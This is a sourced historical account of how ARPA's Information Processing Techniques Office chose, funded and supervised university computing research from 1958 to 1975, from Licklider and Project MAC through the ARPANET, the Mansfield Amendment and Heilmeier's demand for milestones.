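# How ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office funded and supervised its university computing centers

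## The first centers, 1958–1964

The Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) was a small Pentagon office that paid for computing research from 1962 to 1986. It was part of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Defense Department had created for long-range, high-risk work and renamed DARPA in 1972. IPTO supported early research on computer graphics, networks and time-sharing (letting many people use one computer at once, each at a terminal). It also paid for most of the artificial intelligence research at American universities in those years. Most of its money went to a few places, above all MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the contract laboratory SRI, in large, multi-year awards.

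People who held those awards have generally praised the office for supervising them lightly. Their praise is hard to check because DARPA kept few papers. The historian William Aspray (1989), in *An Interview with John McCarthy*, put its holdings at 56 cartons for 25 years of operation. Many of the best details about the early years come from interviews that participants gave a quarter century later, and most of them had benefited from the system.

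### A military assignment

The Defense Department set up ARPA in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* (Van Atta, 2008) lists its first tasks as space, missile defense and the detection of nuclear tests. The historical essay *Extending Interactivity* puts its initial budget at $520 million, three times that of the National Science Foundation. ARPA reported directly to the Secretary of Defense, which kept it out of the rivalry between the Army, Navy and Air Force. It soon lost the space work to NASA and the services. In 1961 Jack Ruina became the first scientist to direct ARPA. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), he let the heads of its offices run research.

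ARPA began working on computing to improve military command and control, the systems through which commanders follow events and issue orders. President Kennedy called for better command and control in 1961, and in June the Pentagon's research directorate gave ARPA the job. A more mundane reason for the assignment was that the Air Force had a surplus computer, the AN/FSQ-32, which it had ordered from IBM for the SAGE air-defense network but turned out not to need. It also had a contractor, the System Development Corporation (SDC) in Santa Monica, whose programmers were running out of SAGE work. ARPA's first computing award, made before the new program had a head, paid SDC to study command and control on the spare machine.

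That November the Institute for Defense Analyses, a think tank serving the Pentagon, gave ARPA a study of what the military should want from computers. It recommended research on programming, on languages for communication between machines and their users, and on processes such as pattern perception, problem solving and learning. Artificial intelligence was therefore on the agenda from the start, though not by that name, but the study did not mention time-sharing.

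Ruina brought J. C. R. Licklider to ARPA in October 1962. Licklider was a psychologist who had worked on radar displays at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and then moved to the consulting firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), where he spent hours a day at the console of a small computer. Most computer users at the time never touched the machine. Under batch processing, they handed in a deck of cards and came back later for a printout. Licklider thought it absurd for a commander to have to write a program in the middle of a battle.

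The National Research Council credits Ruina with founding IPTO to work on the fundamental problems of computing rather than on command and control as such. Licklider remembered the founding as less deliberate. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), he said that Ruina had hired him to run behavioral science and look after the SDC contract. Officials in the secretary's office thought he was running a command-and-control office, and he got them to say "interactive computing" instead whenever he could. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* (Russell, 2001) quotes another recollection, in which Ruina was thinking in terms of command and control and took little persuading. Licklider's version fits the sequence of events better, since the SDC contract and the 1961 study both came before him and neither aimed at time-sharing.

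### Rules that let money move

Before 1962, a university researcher who wanted federal money for computing would probably have tried the Office of Naval Research (ONR) or the National Science Foundation (NSF). ONR, founded in 1946, let its own staff decide what to support. NSF, founded in 1950, sent proposals to outside researchers in the field for peer review, mostly funded individuals, and had to consider how it spread its money across the country. NSF opened its first program for computing only in 1962, and much of its spending on computers bought machines for physicists and chemists.

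Large projects were hard to fund from budgets like that of the Office of Naval Research (ONR). ONR funded Whirlwind, an early MIT computer, and by 1949 the machine was taking nearly 65 percent of the office's money for mathematics research. ONR then planned to cut Whirlwind's funding from $1.15 million a year to $250,000, but the project survived because the Air Force wanted the computer for air defense.

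IPTO followed ONR in relying on staff judgment, but it could place much larger bets. It needed no new law to do so. The National Research Council attributes ARPA's managerial success to the creative use of four mechanisms that already existed:

- "No-year" money did not expire at the end of the fiscal year, so an office could wait for a good proposal without losing its funds.
- ARPA could accept unsolicited proposals, which meant that nobody had to advertise for an idea before paying for it.
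- Sole-source procurement allowed an award to one chosen recipient without competing bids.
- Forward funding committed money several years ahead, long enough to hire staff and see a graduate student through a doctorate.

The use of agents mattered just as much from day to day. ARPA wrote an order, and another defense office turned it into a contract and supplied a monitor to collect the progress reports. Licklider used ONR, its Air Force and Army counterparts, and a purchasing office called Defense Supply Service–Washington, and he believed that one award had gone from concept to contract in two weeks. John McCarthy, who ran the artificial intelligence project at Stanford, liked the purchasing office best because it never asked him a question. He supposed that it normally bought things like pencils. Some of the freedom from paperwork that researchers remember thus came from these offices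 doing the paperwork.

The rule on unsolicited proposals was looser in practice than on paper. Someone warned Licklider early on that a government employee could not write proposals for people and had to respond to suggestions. He got around this by touring the laboratories to ask whether anyone wanted one of four surplus SAGE computers, and what they would do with it. Nobody wanted one, but the conversations led to proposals. The Good Science Project describes a custom that grew up in these years, in which the office called a researcher, the two reached an understanding, and a proposal followed that was "essentially approved before it came through the door." In a few cases Licklider practically wrote the proposal himself, because he could not get the researcher to see that it had to have milestones.

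### Choosing people and places

Licklider remembered a first budget of about $14 million, of which SDC already held $7 million or $9 million (*Extending Interactivity* gives $6 million). He hoped to support about ten laboratories with the rest. He thought one should get well over $1 million and none less than about $300,000, since each needed a computer and people to run it. He wanted ten because, he said, nobody knew whether to believe something new if only one group did it, and he had seen groups in the Boston area lend one another credibility.

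He also wanted to commit three years of funding at the outset, because he did not expect to stay long and wanted to start work that his successors could not easily stop. But by his figures, paying for three years out of one year's budget would have left ten laboratories with roughly $200,000 a year each, which was below his minimum. He described three-year funding only as something he would have liked, whereas the standard account is that IPTO made long awards from the beginning.

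Licklider chose whom to fund by the reputation of their university, by talks he had heard at computer meetings, and by introductions from people he already trusted. When hiring young psychologists for Lincoln Laboratory, his rule of thumb had been to take anyone who scored 85 or better on the Miller Analogies Test, an exam in verbal reasoning, but he could not readily test professors. Proposals came from MIT, Harvard, Berkeley, Stanford and UCLA, among others. When Aspray and Norberg interviewed him, Aspray observed that Michigan, Wayne State and Georgia Tech had substantial computing centers but did not seem to have received money. Licklider thought he had spent behavioral science funds at Michigan. He added that most computing centers were batch-processing shops with little promise for the research he wanted.

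Outsiders had difficulty getting funded. Licklider's one professional colleague, Colonel Cleven, met the many visitors who had something to sell, and Licklider estimated that one in 30 or 40 had anything worth funding. Licklider had no official advisers. He asked some physicists about a new approach to general relativity before turning it down, and he refused to fund BBN, his former employer, to avoid a conflict of interest, but no procedure required him to do either.

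Ruina did not interfere. He had far more money committed to missile defense, and Licklider imagined him reasoning that if $50 or $100 million could go into the re-entry of warheads, $10 or $15 million for computing mattered little. Ruina wanted a periodic report on whether the program was on track. Licklider later told him that it had felt like "a kind of benign neglect." The only real challenge Licklider recalled came from an official in the secretary's office who wanted the money spent differently and had a junior colleague draft a letter questioning the program's value. The colleague warned Licklider, the two agreed to forget about it, and the letter never surfaced. This account flatters Licklider a little, but the program was not under close review if one private conversation could protect it.

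### Project MAC

Licklider wanted others to see the MIT award more than any other. Project MAC, whose initials stood for both Machine-Aided Cognition and Multi-Access Computer, began in 1963 under Robert Fano, a professor of electrical engineering. In *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (Pelkey, 2016), recorded in 1988, Licklider said that the idea of an interdepartmental laboratory at MIT was ARPA's and that Fano decided during a train ride to a conference to lead it. McCarthy, who had left MIT for Stanford in 1962, had heard that Licklider "virtually forced" the project on the institute, but he noted that Fano gave a more symmetrical account.

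Licklider required the proposal to be statesmanlike, since it would be his first and many people would see it. It also had to commit MIT to interactive computing and time-sharing, and to the view that computers are as much for communication as for calculation. He wanted assurance that good people would do the work, and a summer study in which experts from across the industry would help define the field. He also wanted a good deal of help that he preferred to leave out of the text, such as MIT researchers visiting SDC or taking time off to think with him about the whole program.

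MIT could decide which groups took part. It was called a "project" rather than a laboratory because it was to draw on existing laboratories, and Licklider said that MIT had a lot of flexibility in choosing the work. But he considered artificial intelligence, time-sharing, graphics and new input devices essential. He would also have been very unhappy without the biologist Cyrus Levinthal's computer models of protein molecules, which he expected to impress people. He did not much mind whether the work included the civil engineers' programs for analyzing structures. MIT's freedom began after it had agreed on a direction with Licklider, who had chosen an institution whose people already largely shared his views.

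Project MAC received about $25 million between 1963 and 1970, according to a National Research Council history. The history also lists $1 million for MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory but does not say over how long. Artificial intelligence received 4 percent of the money if that figure covers the whole period, or between a quarter and a third if it is a yearly sum. The share is probably unclear in part because the artificial intelligence group drew its money for several years from the MAC block grant, a single large sum that MIT divided among its own projects.

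Licklider openly acknowledged that little of the first result was his. Fernando Corbató had already built a time-sharing system at MIT's computation center, funded by ONR according to Licklider and by NSF according to the National Research Council. Licklider expected to stay only a year and needed something to show quickly, so he funded the completion of work already under way. ARPA's support expanded the project by giving MIT a machine it could dedicate to time-sharing, and by 1964 Corbató's system had 24 terminals across the campus.

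### Carnegie, Stanford and SRI

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were early ARPA contractors at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, which became Carnegie Mellon in 1967. McCarthy told Aspray that, unlike at the other centers, the agency supported computer science at Carnegie as a whole and did not separate out the artificial intelligence work, which Carnegie at first called "complex information processing." Neither McCarthy nor Licklider gave Aspray a figure for the first awards to Carnegie or SRI in their interviews.

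McCarthy also associated the phrase "center of excellence" with Carnegie. He first said that ARPA called Carnegie by that name, then that Carnegie had used it for itself, and he thought he had picked it up from Edward Feigenbaum, a Carnegie graduate who came to Stanford. Aspray replied that Licklider had used the phrase from the very early days of IPTO, and McCarthy agreed that he had probably started it, "or maybe the CMU people did." This is thin evidence for a term that historians now apply freely to the early 1960s. In 1988, Licklider himself used the term "cognitive center" for something he had hoped to create in Texas or the Midwest. Robert Kahn, who headed IPTO from 1979 to 1985, did use "centers of excellence" for a program of his own, in a recollection that appears in Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*.

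The office's direction affected SDC most. Licklider disliked SDC's attachment to batch processing, trimmed its budget, and gave a contract to a small firm run by Edward Fredkin, a former BBN colleague, so that Fredkin could promote Cambridge's ideas about time-sharing at SDC in Santa Monica. SDC's staff did not like being told what to do, but they converted the surplus SAGE machine to time-sharing. Licklider admitted feeling that he was "cheating a little bit" by imposing his vision on people who had every right to their own.

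The conversion affected Douglas Engelbart at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Engelbart was designing ways for people to write and organize ideas at a screen, with a small amount of support from the Air Force. IPTO began funding him early in 1963. He had proposed a computer on his own premises with an interactive workstation, but Licklider asked him instead to connect a display to SDC's machine, more than 300 miles to the south, and to experiment through its new time-sharing system. Engelbart later called that first year very unproductive for "various reasons," so the remote machine may not have been the only cause. Licklider recalled only that IPTO had been generous. He said Engelbart had been working with very little money and "we funded him pretty well."

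McCarthy arrived at Stanford in the fall of 1962 with a small PDP-1 computer that its maker had almost given him, and applied to Licklider for money to do artificial intelligence research. Licklider was reluctant at first because he felt the two had been too close at BBN. McCarthy suggested sending the proposal out for review. Licklider did not do so, but eventually gave him a small contract. The story that IPTO refused McCarthy a time-sharing system of his own overstates this reluctance. Much larger funding came after Licklider left in July 1964. The biographical memoir *John McCarthy (1927-2011)* dates a great increase in ARPA support to 1965, including a million-dollar computer facility that was in use from mid-1966.

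McCarthy said only that Stanford had "no charter" to do research on time-sharing. This limited the subject of the contract but not the equipment. He and his colleague Patrick Suppes put a time-sharing system on the PDP-1 with what he thought was an NSF grant, and his laboratory later built another for the ARPA machine. His one regret about the missing charter was that his group did not have to write papers about the system it built, and some of its innovations were lost. He said that once the money arrived, the agency never tried to influence how he spent it. McCarthy (1990) read the transcript of the interview and found very few errors, though he warned that some of his answers were sketchy.

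## How a few managers ran the program, 1964–1972

Ivan Sutherland, a 26-year-old Army lieutenant, succeeded Licklider. For his doctorate at MIT he had written Sketchpad, an early program for drawing on a computer screen. He at first declined the job as too large for him, and he said in the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Ivan Sutherland* (1989) that he believed nobody else would take it. ARPA's director, Robert Sproull, drafted a press release about "Dr. Sutherland." The Pentagon press office changed the title to "Lt.," Sproull changed it back, and the release never went out.

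Sutherland worked with a secretary and an administrator, Al Blue, and later hired Robert Taylor from NASA as his deputy. Taylor succeeded him in 1966. Lawrence Roberts, who had shared an office with Sutherland in graduate school, arrived at the end of that year and ran IPTO from about 1969 to 1973. Interviews these three men gave long afterwards are the main evidence for how the office worked. They were describing their own management, and they sometimes disagree about who started what.

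### From conversation to contract

IPTO's graphics program at the University of Utah began when David Evans moved there and came to the office to say he had ideas about graphics and wanted to start something. Sutherland already knew Evans because Evans had run the office's time-sharing project at Berkeley.

As under Licklider, talks with researchers largely decided what was funded. Sutherland said that a thick proposal that arrived complete was probably too late, because the researchers had fixed the plan before he could fit it into his program. To judge whether the work made sense and whether the person in charge knew the subject, he visited researchers at their laboratories, and he spent more than half his working days traveling.

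The next step was approval. Blue, whom Russell quotes, said that a program manager with a good idea had to convince two people, the head of his office and the director of ARPA. Often the office head was also the sponsor, so only the director had to be convinced. Roberts would explain his plans to the director in a meeting, with an accompanying paper, and later send up a formal order with matching wording. He needed no formal evaluation by outsiders, though Sutherland did have to justify in writing an award made without competing bids. Blue remembered having an idea one morning and a researcher at work under a letter of intent by four o'clock the next day.

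ARPA still left the contracting to the military services. It sent them an order, which Sutherland called "in effect, a check." He liked to use the Office of Naval Research for universities because it understood them. He thought he had used the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory, for Utah because he hoped the laboratory's staff would learn from the work.

Taylor enlarged the Utah award and remembered it as his own initiative. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert (Bob) W. Taylor* (2008), he said he had suggested a "Center of Excellence of Graphics" to Evans and had taken the idea from ARPA's materials science program. Fano credited Licklider with the idea in an interview that Russell quotes. Sutherland and Taylor, the two directors who funded Evans, both later worked with him at Utah. ARPA supported Sutherland's students there, and Evans created a job for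 Taylor when Taylor left the Pentagon.

In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts* (1989), Roberts described how renewals worked, using MIT as his example. Each year the office met the researchers, heard what they wanted to do, and accepted or refused it piece by piece. MIT wrote its overall proposal only after that. The proposal might go through two rounds of drafts, with Roberts objecting that a passage was badly written, that it would not help him sell the program, or that he would not pay for that piece. He admitted that he probably used Congress as an excuse a lot, when the biggest factor was his own view of whether the work would make a substantial difference to the country.

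MIT divided its block grant among its own projects after this meeting, so the surviving proposals would show what IPTO had agreed to rather than everything MIT had wanted.

### Ten contracts to a manager

Roberts worked out his approach by looking at how the Army, Navy and Air Force managed research. A service officer might have $200,000 to distribute in $10,000 awards. He would have 20 awards to supervise, but the whole sum would pay for only about three full-time researchers. Roberts thought the job would attract nobody more capable than a manager of three people, and that this would limit the quality of the funding decisions.

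An IPTO manager with $10 million, in contracts averaging $1 million, had ten awards to watch. He controlled 50 times as much money as the service officer and had half as many recipients. Roberts told his staff to keep to that average, so anyone who wanted a small contract needed a big one to balance it. He would not hire more people to handle the paperwork. The technical staff grew from two or three when he started to about four when he left. He guessed that he and Taylor had each handled $10 million or $20 million. An even split of the $16 million budget he remembered finding would have given them $8 million each, so his guess fits only after the budget had grown.

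Large contracts also made visits worthwhile. Roberts could justify a trip to see a $1 million laboratory, but not ten trips to see projects of $100,000 each. If ten people were writing a piece of software together, he looked at how much the group was producing instead of interviewing each person.

Roberts learned more about a center as a whole than about any one project in it. Project MAC presented all its work at once, and he conceded that its leaders "might have been able to hide some little things." He expected them to deal with weak projects themselves, because poor overall results would cost the center money. In effect, IPTO left the closest supervision of projects to the centers' own leaders.

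The arithmetic also favored groups that already had contracts. Roberts could fund a $50,000 project, but he usually sent the researcher to the Air Force or another agency, or put the work under a large contract such as MAC. He called the process "very introverted" and said new contractors were uncommon. One exception was a University of Hawaii group working on packet radio (computer communication by radio), which won a contract although nobody in the office knew anyone there.

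To decide what deserved his attention, Sutherland followed advice from Russell Kirsch of the National Bureau of Standards. He compared the office's budget with his own income and scaled each contract accordingly. On that scale, funding Project MAC was like buying a car, and funding a minor study was like buying lunch. Kirsch warned that officials waste time arguing over sums they can imagine spending themselves.

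Norberg (1997), in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation*, credited the directors and managers with conceiving, designing, funding and monitoring the projects, and with much of the work of spreading the results. Norberg had interviewed Roberts, so this judgment is not fully independent of the managers' own accounts. But Taylor's dealings with the computer maker SDS illustrate how far a manager could go. Taylor offered the company Berkeley's time-sharing design free if it would sell the system as a product. Its head, Max Palevsky, said the Berkeley group was playing in a sandbox, and Taylor told him to get out. A few minutes later, one of Palevsky's staff came back and asked how he could help. Taylor let him demonstrate the system to customers on the terminal in his Pentagon office until 19 were ready to buy, and SDS then built it as the 940.

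Taylor thought nobody should hold the job for long, because of the money and leverage that came with it. Roberts likewise wanted his staff to leave after three to five years.

### Paying ahead

Roberts found that most of the large projects had already received money for future years, which he called being "double-funded." Project MAC, he said, was paid up for three years. He could therefore skip a center's payment without stopping its work and spend that year's appropriation on something new.

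By Roberts's account, the office had about $16 million a year when he arrived. The existing centers already held enough money to run for a year, so most of the new appropriation could go to new projects. Together, the old and new work came to about $30 million. Roberts then told Congress that he was spending $30 million and asked for that amount. He said that Congress agreed, and that he did the same thing the next year to reach $45 million. This was risky because once the reserves ran out, he would need a larger budget or have to cut something.

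Roberts's account is some of the best evidence that IPTO paid centers years in advance, as Licklider had hoped to do. Roberts credited Licklider with the reserves, but Licklider had been gone for more than two years by then. If MAC still had three years of money, Sutherland or Taylor must have kept adding to it.

The budget figures are more doubtful. When Norberg interviewed Roberts, he showed him congressional records of an $18 million appropriation for 1967, rising modestly to about $28 million in 1971. Roberts replied that the office had been operating at about $50 million and that a piece must be missing. He suggested that the missing money might be in another budget category, since he had moved projects between categories depending on what Congress favored at the time. Norberg could not confirm this.

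Drawing on reserves could explain a gap between spending and appropriations for a year or two, but hardly a lasting gap of $20 million. If IPTO was spending $45 million by 1969, that was 18 percent of the roughly $250 million that Roberts remembered as ARPA's whole budget. Russell puts IPTO's share in the 1960s at 5 to 10 percent, but he took that range from a history that Norberg co-wrote, so it may rest on the same congressional records. The lower figures are still safer, because they come from documents and nobody has accounted for the difference.

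Even by Roberts's figures, most of the growth went to work other than basic research at the universities. He said that funding for basic research had stayed at about the level Licklider set, around $15 million, because he could not have gotten $50 million for it. The rest had to go to things Congress could see, such as a network or a very fast computer. He usually started a new project with money already approved for something similar and asked for a separate budget once the project existed, because in his experience Congress was much more willing to continue a program than to start one.

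### The investigators' meetings

Sutherland called researchers together only when he had a particular reason. One meeting was about getting access to an IBM machine with an unusually large memory. Another was about a standard character set for computers, and there Alan Perlis of Carnegie said he favored standards and proposed his own. Sutherland thought Taylor had begun the regular meetings of principal investigators (PIs), the leaders of the funded projects.

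At these meetings, the PIs took turns describing their work. Roberts remembered no general topics before 1967, and nobody was assigned to sum up at the end. The 1965 to 1971 agendas that Norberg read list little more than discussion and information exchange.

Roberts also asked the PIs for advice, both at the meetings and individually. He named Perlis, Keith Uncapher, Wesley Clark, and the brothers Ivan and Bert Sutherland as people whose advice he valued. When a stranger submitted a proposal, the office read it, visited the group, and usually talked to others in the field to make sure nobody was already doing the work. Roberts called this peer review and said that the reviewers "probably did not even realize" how much of it they were doing. It differed from NSF's peer review because the reviewers cast no votes and Roberts was free to ignore them. Their own funding also came from the same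 budget.

Sutherland said that ARPA had never had peer review, and that the ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer project he started at the University of Illinois, could not have begun under it. But before approving the machine, he informally consulted about half a dozen experts he had chosen, including Sidney Fernbach of the Livermore weapons laboratory. They discussed it in front of ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, and liked the idea. Sutherland himself observed that an official can get any result he wants from peer review by choosing the reviewers.

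### A network the centers did not want

IPTO's first attempt at a computer network failed. Sutherland had persuaded the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA) to try connecting its three large computers, and he later attributed the failure to a lack of interest among the people there. He concluded that a sponsor could choose whether to support researchers' ideas, but could not get good research by telling them what to do.

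Taylor tried again in February 1966. He had to move between several terminals, perhaps three, each connected to a different time-sharing system. He had also noticed that people who shared a computer became a community. In the Computer History Museum's *Interview of Bob Taylor* (2010), he said that the obvious next step was to connect these communities as though they shared a single system. Herzfeld agreed and took $1 million from another program to pay for it. Taylor (2004) wrote that only he and Herzfeld took part in the decision.

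In a popular account that Russell quotes, Taylor marvels that the conversation took only 20 minutes. The decision was quick partly because Taylor and Herzfeld both knew the subject. Herzfeld had followed Licklider's ideas for years, and Taylor had already paid for a 1965 test that sent data between Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts and SDC in California.

Taylor wanted Roberts, then at Lincoln Laboratory, to manage the project. Roberts refused repeatedly during 1966 because he was enjoying his research. Taylor then remembered that ARPA supplied 51 percent of the laboratory's funding, and asked Herzfeld to call the laboratory's director. Roberts's superiors told him the move would be good for him and for the laboratory, and he accepted. Taylor liked to say that he had "blackmailed him into fame." Taylor's and Roberts's separate accounts agree on the main points, though Roberts added that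 he had also come to want a wider audience for his work.

Roberts presented the network to the PIs at a meeting at Michigan in early 1967. A history of the project by BBN, the contractor, treats this meeting as important, but Taylor did not remember it that way, and networks were not on the agenda. Roberts explained that he had used part of the meeting to describe what ARPA was going to build and what he expected each PI to contribute. He pressed them, but not too hard at that stage.

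He believed they would have turned the project down if he had asked for a vote. They thought a network was a good idea for some later date and did not want to give up time on their own computers. Taylor remembered some enthusiasm and some definite lack of it, while Sutherland recalled general resistance. Russell also reports "tremendous resistance," citing Vint Cerf, who later helped design the Internet's protocols. These accounts agree, although they are mostly the managers' memories of what the researchers thought.

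The meeting did improve the design. Roberts had planned to build the networking software into each center's main computer. In a cab after the meeting, Clark, who had designed some of the first small computers, suggested putting a small machine beside each large one to handle the connection. Roberts adopted the idea, and it became the basis of the ARPANET. At a conference in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, the British computer scientist Donald Davies's group argued with Roberts through the night and persuaded him to consider lines of about 50 kilobits a second instead of 9.6. Roberts readily changed his mind about the design but remained committed to building the network.

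Roberts recalled telling the universities, "We are going to build a network and you are going to participate." He also refused to buy them new computers until they had used up all the computing available through the network. This was a strong threat because the centers depended on ARPA for their machines and each wanted its own. Roberts said that Marvin Minsky at MIT and McCarthy at Stanford fought the network at first but praised it a couple of years later, when their groups could exchange papers and programs. Sutherland saw the same change of heart.

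The network also changed how IPTO chose a contractor. Taylor, the office's director, said that all its earlier projects had come from unsolicited proposals, but this time it wrote a specification and invited bids. Evaluators ranked another company first and BBN second. Taylor overruled them because he thought that people from a corporate culture would not get on with the universities, whereas BBN's staff came from the same research groups as IPTO's other contractors. Taylor is the only source for this account, and he could not remember whether the top-ranked company was Raytheon or Sylvania.

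### Compilers and the ILLIAC IV

Roberts was equally direct about research he considered finished. He told MIT that he no longer wanted to pay for work on compilers, which translate programming languages into machine instructions. He saw little point in 10 percent improvements and said he did not need another language. The researchers were upset, and the university did not want him interfering with its professors. Roberts replied that MIT could pay for the work itself. He later stopped funding new operating systems too, once BBN had produced one called TENEX.

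The order to MIT's compiler group is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's statement that ARPA never tried to influence how he spent its money. But the two accounts concern different universities, and McCarthy was working on something Roberts wanted. A researcher in a favored field might never have received such an order. Roberts let the centers manage their own work, but he could end a line of research they wanted to continue.

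He thought he had been too lenient with the ILLIAC IV. The project started when Daniel Slotnick told Sutherland that his employer, Westinghouse, would not let him build the computer he wanted. Sutherland introduced him to several universities, and Slotnick settled at Illinois. The machine was to have many processors working at the same time, which was then a new approach. Sutherland also hoped it would push manufacturers to make better components. Burroughs was the main contractor. Texas Instruments, which was to supply the processing elements, tried a method of wiring chips that did not work.

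The Illinois group wanted to use emitter-coupled logic, a very fast type of circuit. Roberts came to believe that this was a mistake because the technology was not ready and slower parts would have reduced performance only a little. He said it was dangerous to try for the fastest machine and the newest design at the same time. He regretted not getting involved in such decisions earlier and more forcefully.

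The other principal investigators would probably have preferred to end the ILLIAC IV project and have the money themselves. Roberts told them that the project brought in more from Congress than it cost, because he could present the machine as the fastest computer in the country. He gave no figures for this.

He took a direct part in the project. He attended the reviews with Burroughs and the university, and joined in the decision to use semiconductor memory, which he said nobody had used before, instead of the thin magnetic films that were ready for production. He had no doubt about his authority on the larger questions, and said of the memory decision, "If I had differed, I would have won." The engineers settled the details of the circuits without him.

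## Tighter control, 1969–1986

### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 Congress restricted the research that the Defense Department could pay for. Section 203 of Public Law 91-121, the defense authorization act for 1970, required each project to have "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation," as Telepolis quotes it. The National Research Council quotes the test as "direct or apparent," which would have been easier to pass. The sponsor, Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana, believed that the department was out of control over Vietnam and that basic research belonged with NSF.

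The Mansfield Amendment allowed basic research if somebody could name the military function it served, so a lot depended on how the office described its work. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the amendment more broadly, as a ban on basic research. Congress softened the wording and then repealed the provision, within a year according to the book, but the Pentagon had already changed its own rules and left them in place.

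Lawrence Roberts, who was then running IPTO, adapted to the amendment by changing how he funded research and how he described it to Congress. Defense budgets classify basic research as 6.1 and exploratory development, which is aimed at practical use, as 6.2. In the 1960s, all of IPTO's money was 6.1. Roberts told the Charles Babbage Institute that the amendment made more 6.2 money available, so he expanded IPTO's work in that category and kept basic research at the same level. He also rewrote his descriptions of artificial intelligence for Congress to emphasize its possible military impact over theory. When Arthur Norberg asked him whether the programs really supported military roles, he answered, "More than they were before they were restated."

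The new rules gave Roberts more paperwork, and he had to take on more development work so that he could defend his mix of projects. But he treated the amendment mainly as a change in which projects he could win support for. The National Research Council also sees some benefit in the amendment, because 6.2 money let IPTO try out the ideas of the 1960s on a large scale. Basic research elsewhere in the Pentagon did suffer. NSF's computing office raised its spending on basic research from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973, which made up for only part of the loss.

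### A program with a target

Roberts designed the Speech Understanding Research program, which ran from 1971 to 1976, for this climate. He estimated how fast computers would improve and concluded that machines powerful enough to use the results of five years of speech research would be available at about the time the research ended. He tried the idea on the principal investigators one by one, then started the program as he usually did, with money he already had, in this case for artificial intelligence. The investigators also helped review the bids.

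Unlike the block grants, the speech understanding program had a goal that anyone could check. A committee under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon asked for a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and get the meaning wrong less than 10 percent of the time. Groups at Carnegie Mellon, BBN and SDC competed to build one. In the 1976 tests, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system had an error rate of about 5 percent, while the BBN and SDC systems had error rates above 50 percent. Harpy could handle only sentences that followed a restricted artificial grammar. The committee's goal allowed this restriction, but it left Harpy far from being able to understand ordinary conversation.

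DARPA did not pay for a follow-up to the speech research. Roland and Shiman say that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975, cut speech research drastically because it had missed its benchmarks. Telepolis says he ended it even though it had met its milestones. Both accounts have some basis, since one system reached the goal and others fell far short.

A better score in 1976 might not have saved the speech program. Marvin Denicoff, who supported computer science at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that Heilmeier had wanted to eliminate artificial intelligence altogether. Heilmeier asked JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the Pentagon, to look into the field. By Denicoff's account, after a bitter political fight Heilmeier settled for ending the speech program, "just one pound of flesh." Denicoff was an ally of the researchers, so this is one side's version.

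### Heilmeier's questions

Heilmeier was an electrical engineer who had worked on liquid crystal displays at RCA and then overseen electronics and computing research in the secretary of defense's office. In an interview for DARPA (2007), he said that some of his predecessors had gotten out of the habit of reading the orders that released the agency's money. He read every one. He and his staff also settled on a set of questions for proposals, which they called the Catechism:

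- What are you trying to do, in words without jargon?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it can succeed?
- If you succeed, what difference will it make to national security?
- What are the risks, and do you have a plan to reduce them?
- How long will it take, how much will it cost, and what are the "midterm and final exams"?

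Roland and Shiman print a different list of six questions, with three about measuring progress and none about cost or national security. The wording evidently changed as people retold it, and the 2007 version may be tidier than the questions a program manager faced in 1975.

Under Roberts, each order had followed a conversation with the director. Heilmeier wanted each order to list milestones and "deliverables," the concrete things DARPA would receive. He often concluded that artificial intelligence programs were too unfocused to qualify.

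He also called the agency "NSF West," meaning that it had become a second National Science Foundation on the Pentagon's side of the Potomac. He believed DARPA existed to serve the military, as NASA existed to explore space, and should choose its research accordingly. He objected to supporting an institution as such. "We're not funding a university—we're funding ideas," he said in 2007, and he did not care whether a good idea came from a famous university or from "Succotash College." Robert Kahn, then a program manager, recalled that DARPA phased out a program of centers of excellence for much the same reason.

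Artificial intelligence researchers sent a delegation to see Heilmeier. In his recollection, which Roland and Shiman quote, they said that his job was to get the money to good people and not ask questions. He told them, in stronger language, that this was irresponsible. Others said that they were too busy to write proposals, or that the field was too complicated to explain to outsiders. He scoffed at the excuse about proposals and studied the technical material himself.

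This is Heilmeier's account of what his opponents said, and it makes them look foolish, but it fits how the office worked. The office had long settled its projects in conversation before anyone wrote a proposal, so a director who judged the program by its paperwork would have found little to persuade him.

Heilmeier and the laboratories eventually agreed that DARPA would continue to pay for basic research if the laboratories also worked on some near-term problems he named. One was to recognize individual Morse code operators by their "fist," the way they tapped the key. Another was to detect submarines from the wiggly lines that acoustic sensors drew on paper, which some Navy analysts could do by eye. Heilmeier considered both efforts reasonably successful and said they gave him something useful to tell Congress. He admitted that he did not understand some of the other research and had brought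 in people to evaluate it.

### Licklider's second term

J. C. R. Licklider returned as IPTO's director in January 1974, a year before Heilmeier took over the agency, and found that he had much less freedom to start projects. Stephen Lukasik, DARPA's director, believed that every proposal had to include milestones. Licklider thought one Stanford proposal was full of excellent ideas, but somebody had to restructure it and add milestones to meet DARPA's requirements. Les Earnest of the Stanford laboratory later objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries." Licklider had asked for milestones himself in the 1960s, but by 1974 DARPA's director expected more of them and researchers were used to working without them.

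Heilmeier pressed Licklider to show how artificial intelligence served the Defense Department. On April 2, 1975, Licklider sent his researchers an email warning of an "accelerating" tendency in the director's office to devalue basic research in favor of solving the department's pressing problems ad hoc. The email is better evidence than most surviving sources on IPTO because Licklider wrote it during the dispute. It also supports Heilmeier's account of what he was trying to do, since the two men agreed on the direction of the change, though not on whether it was good.

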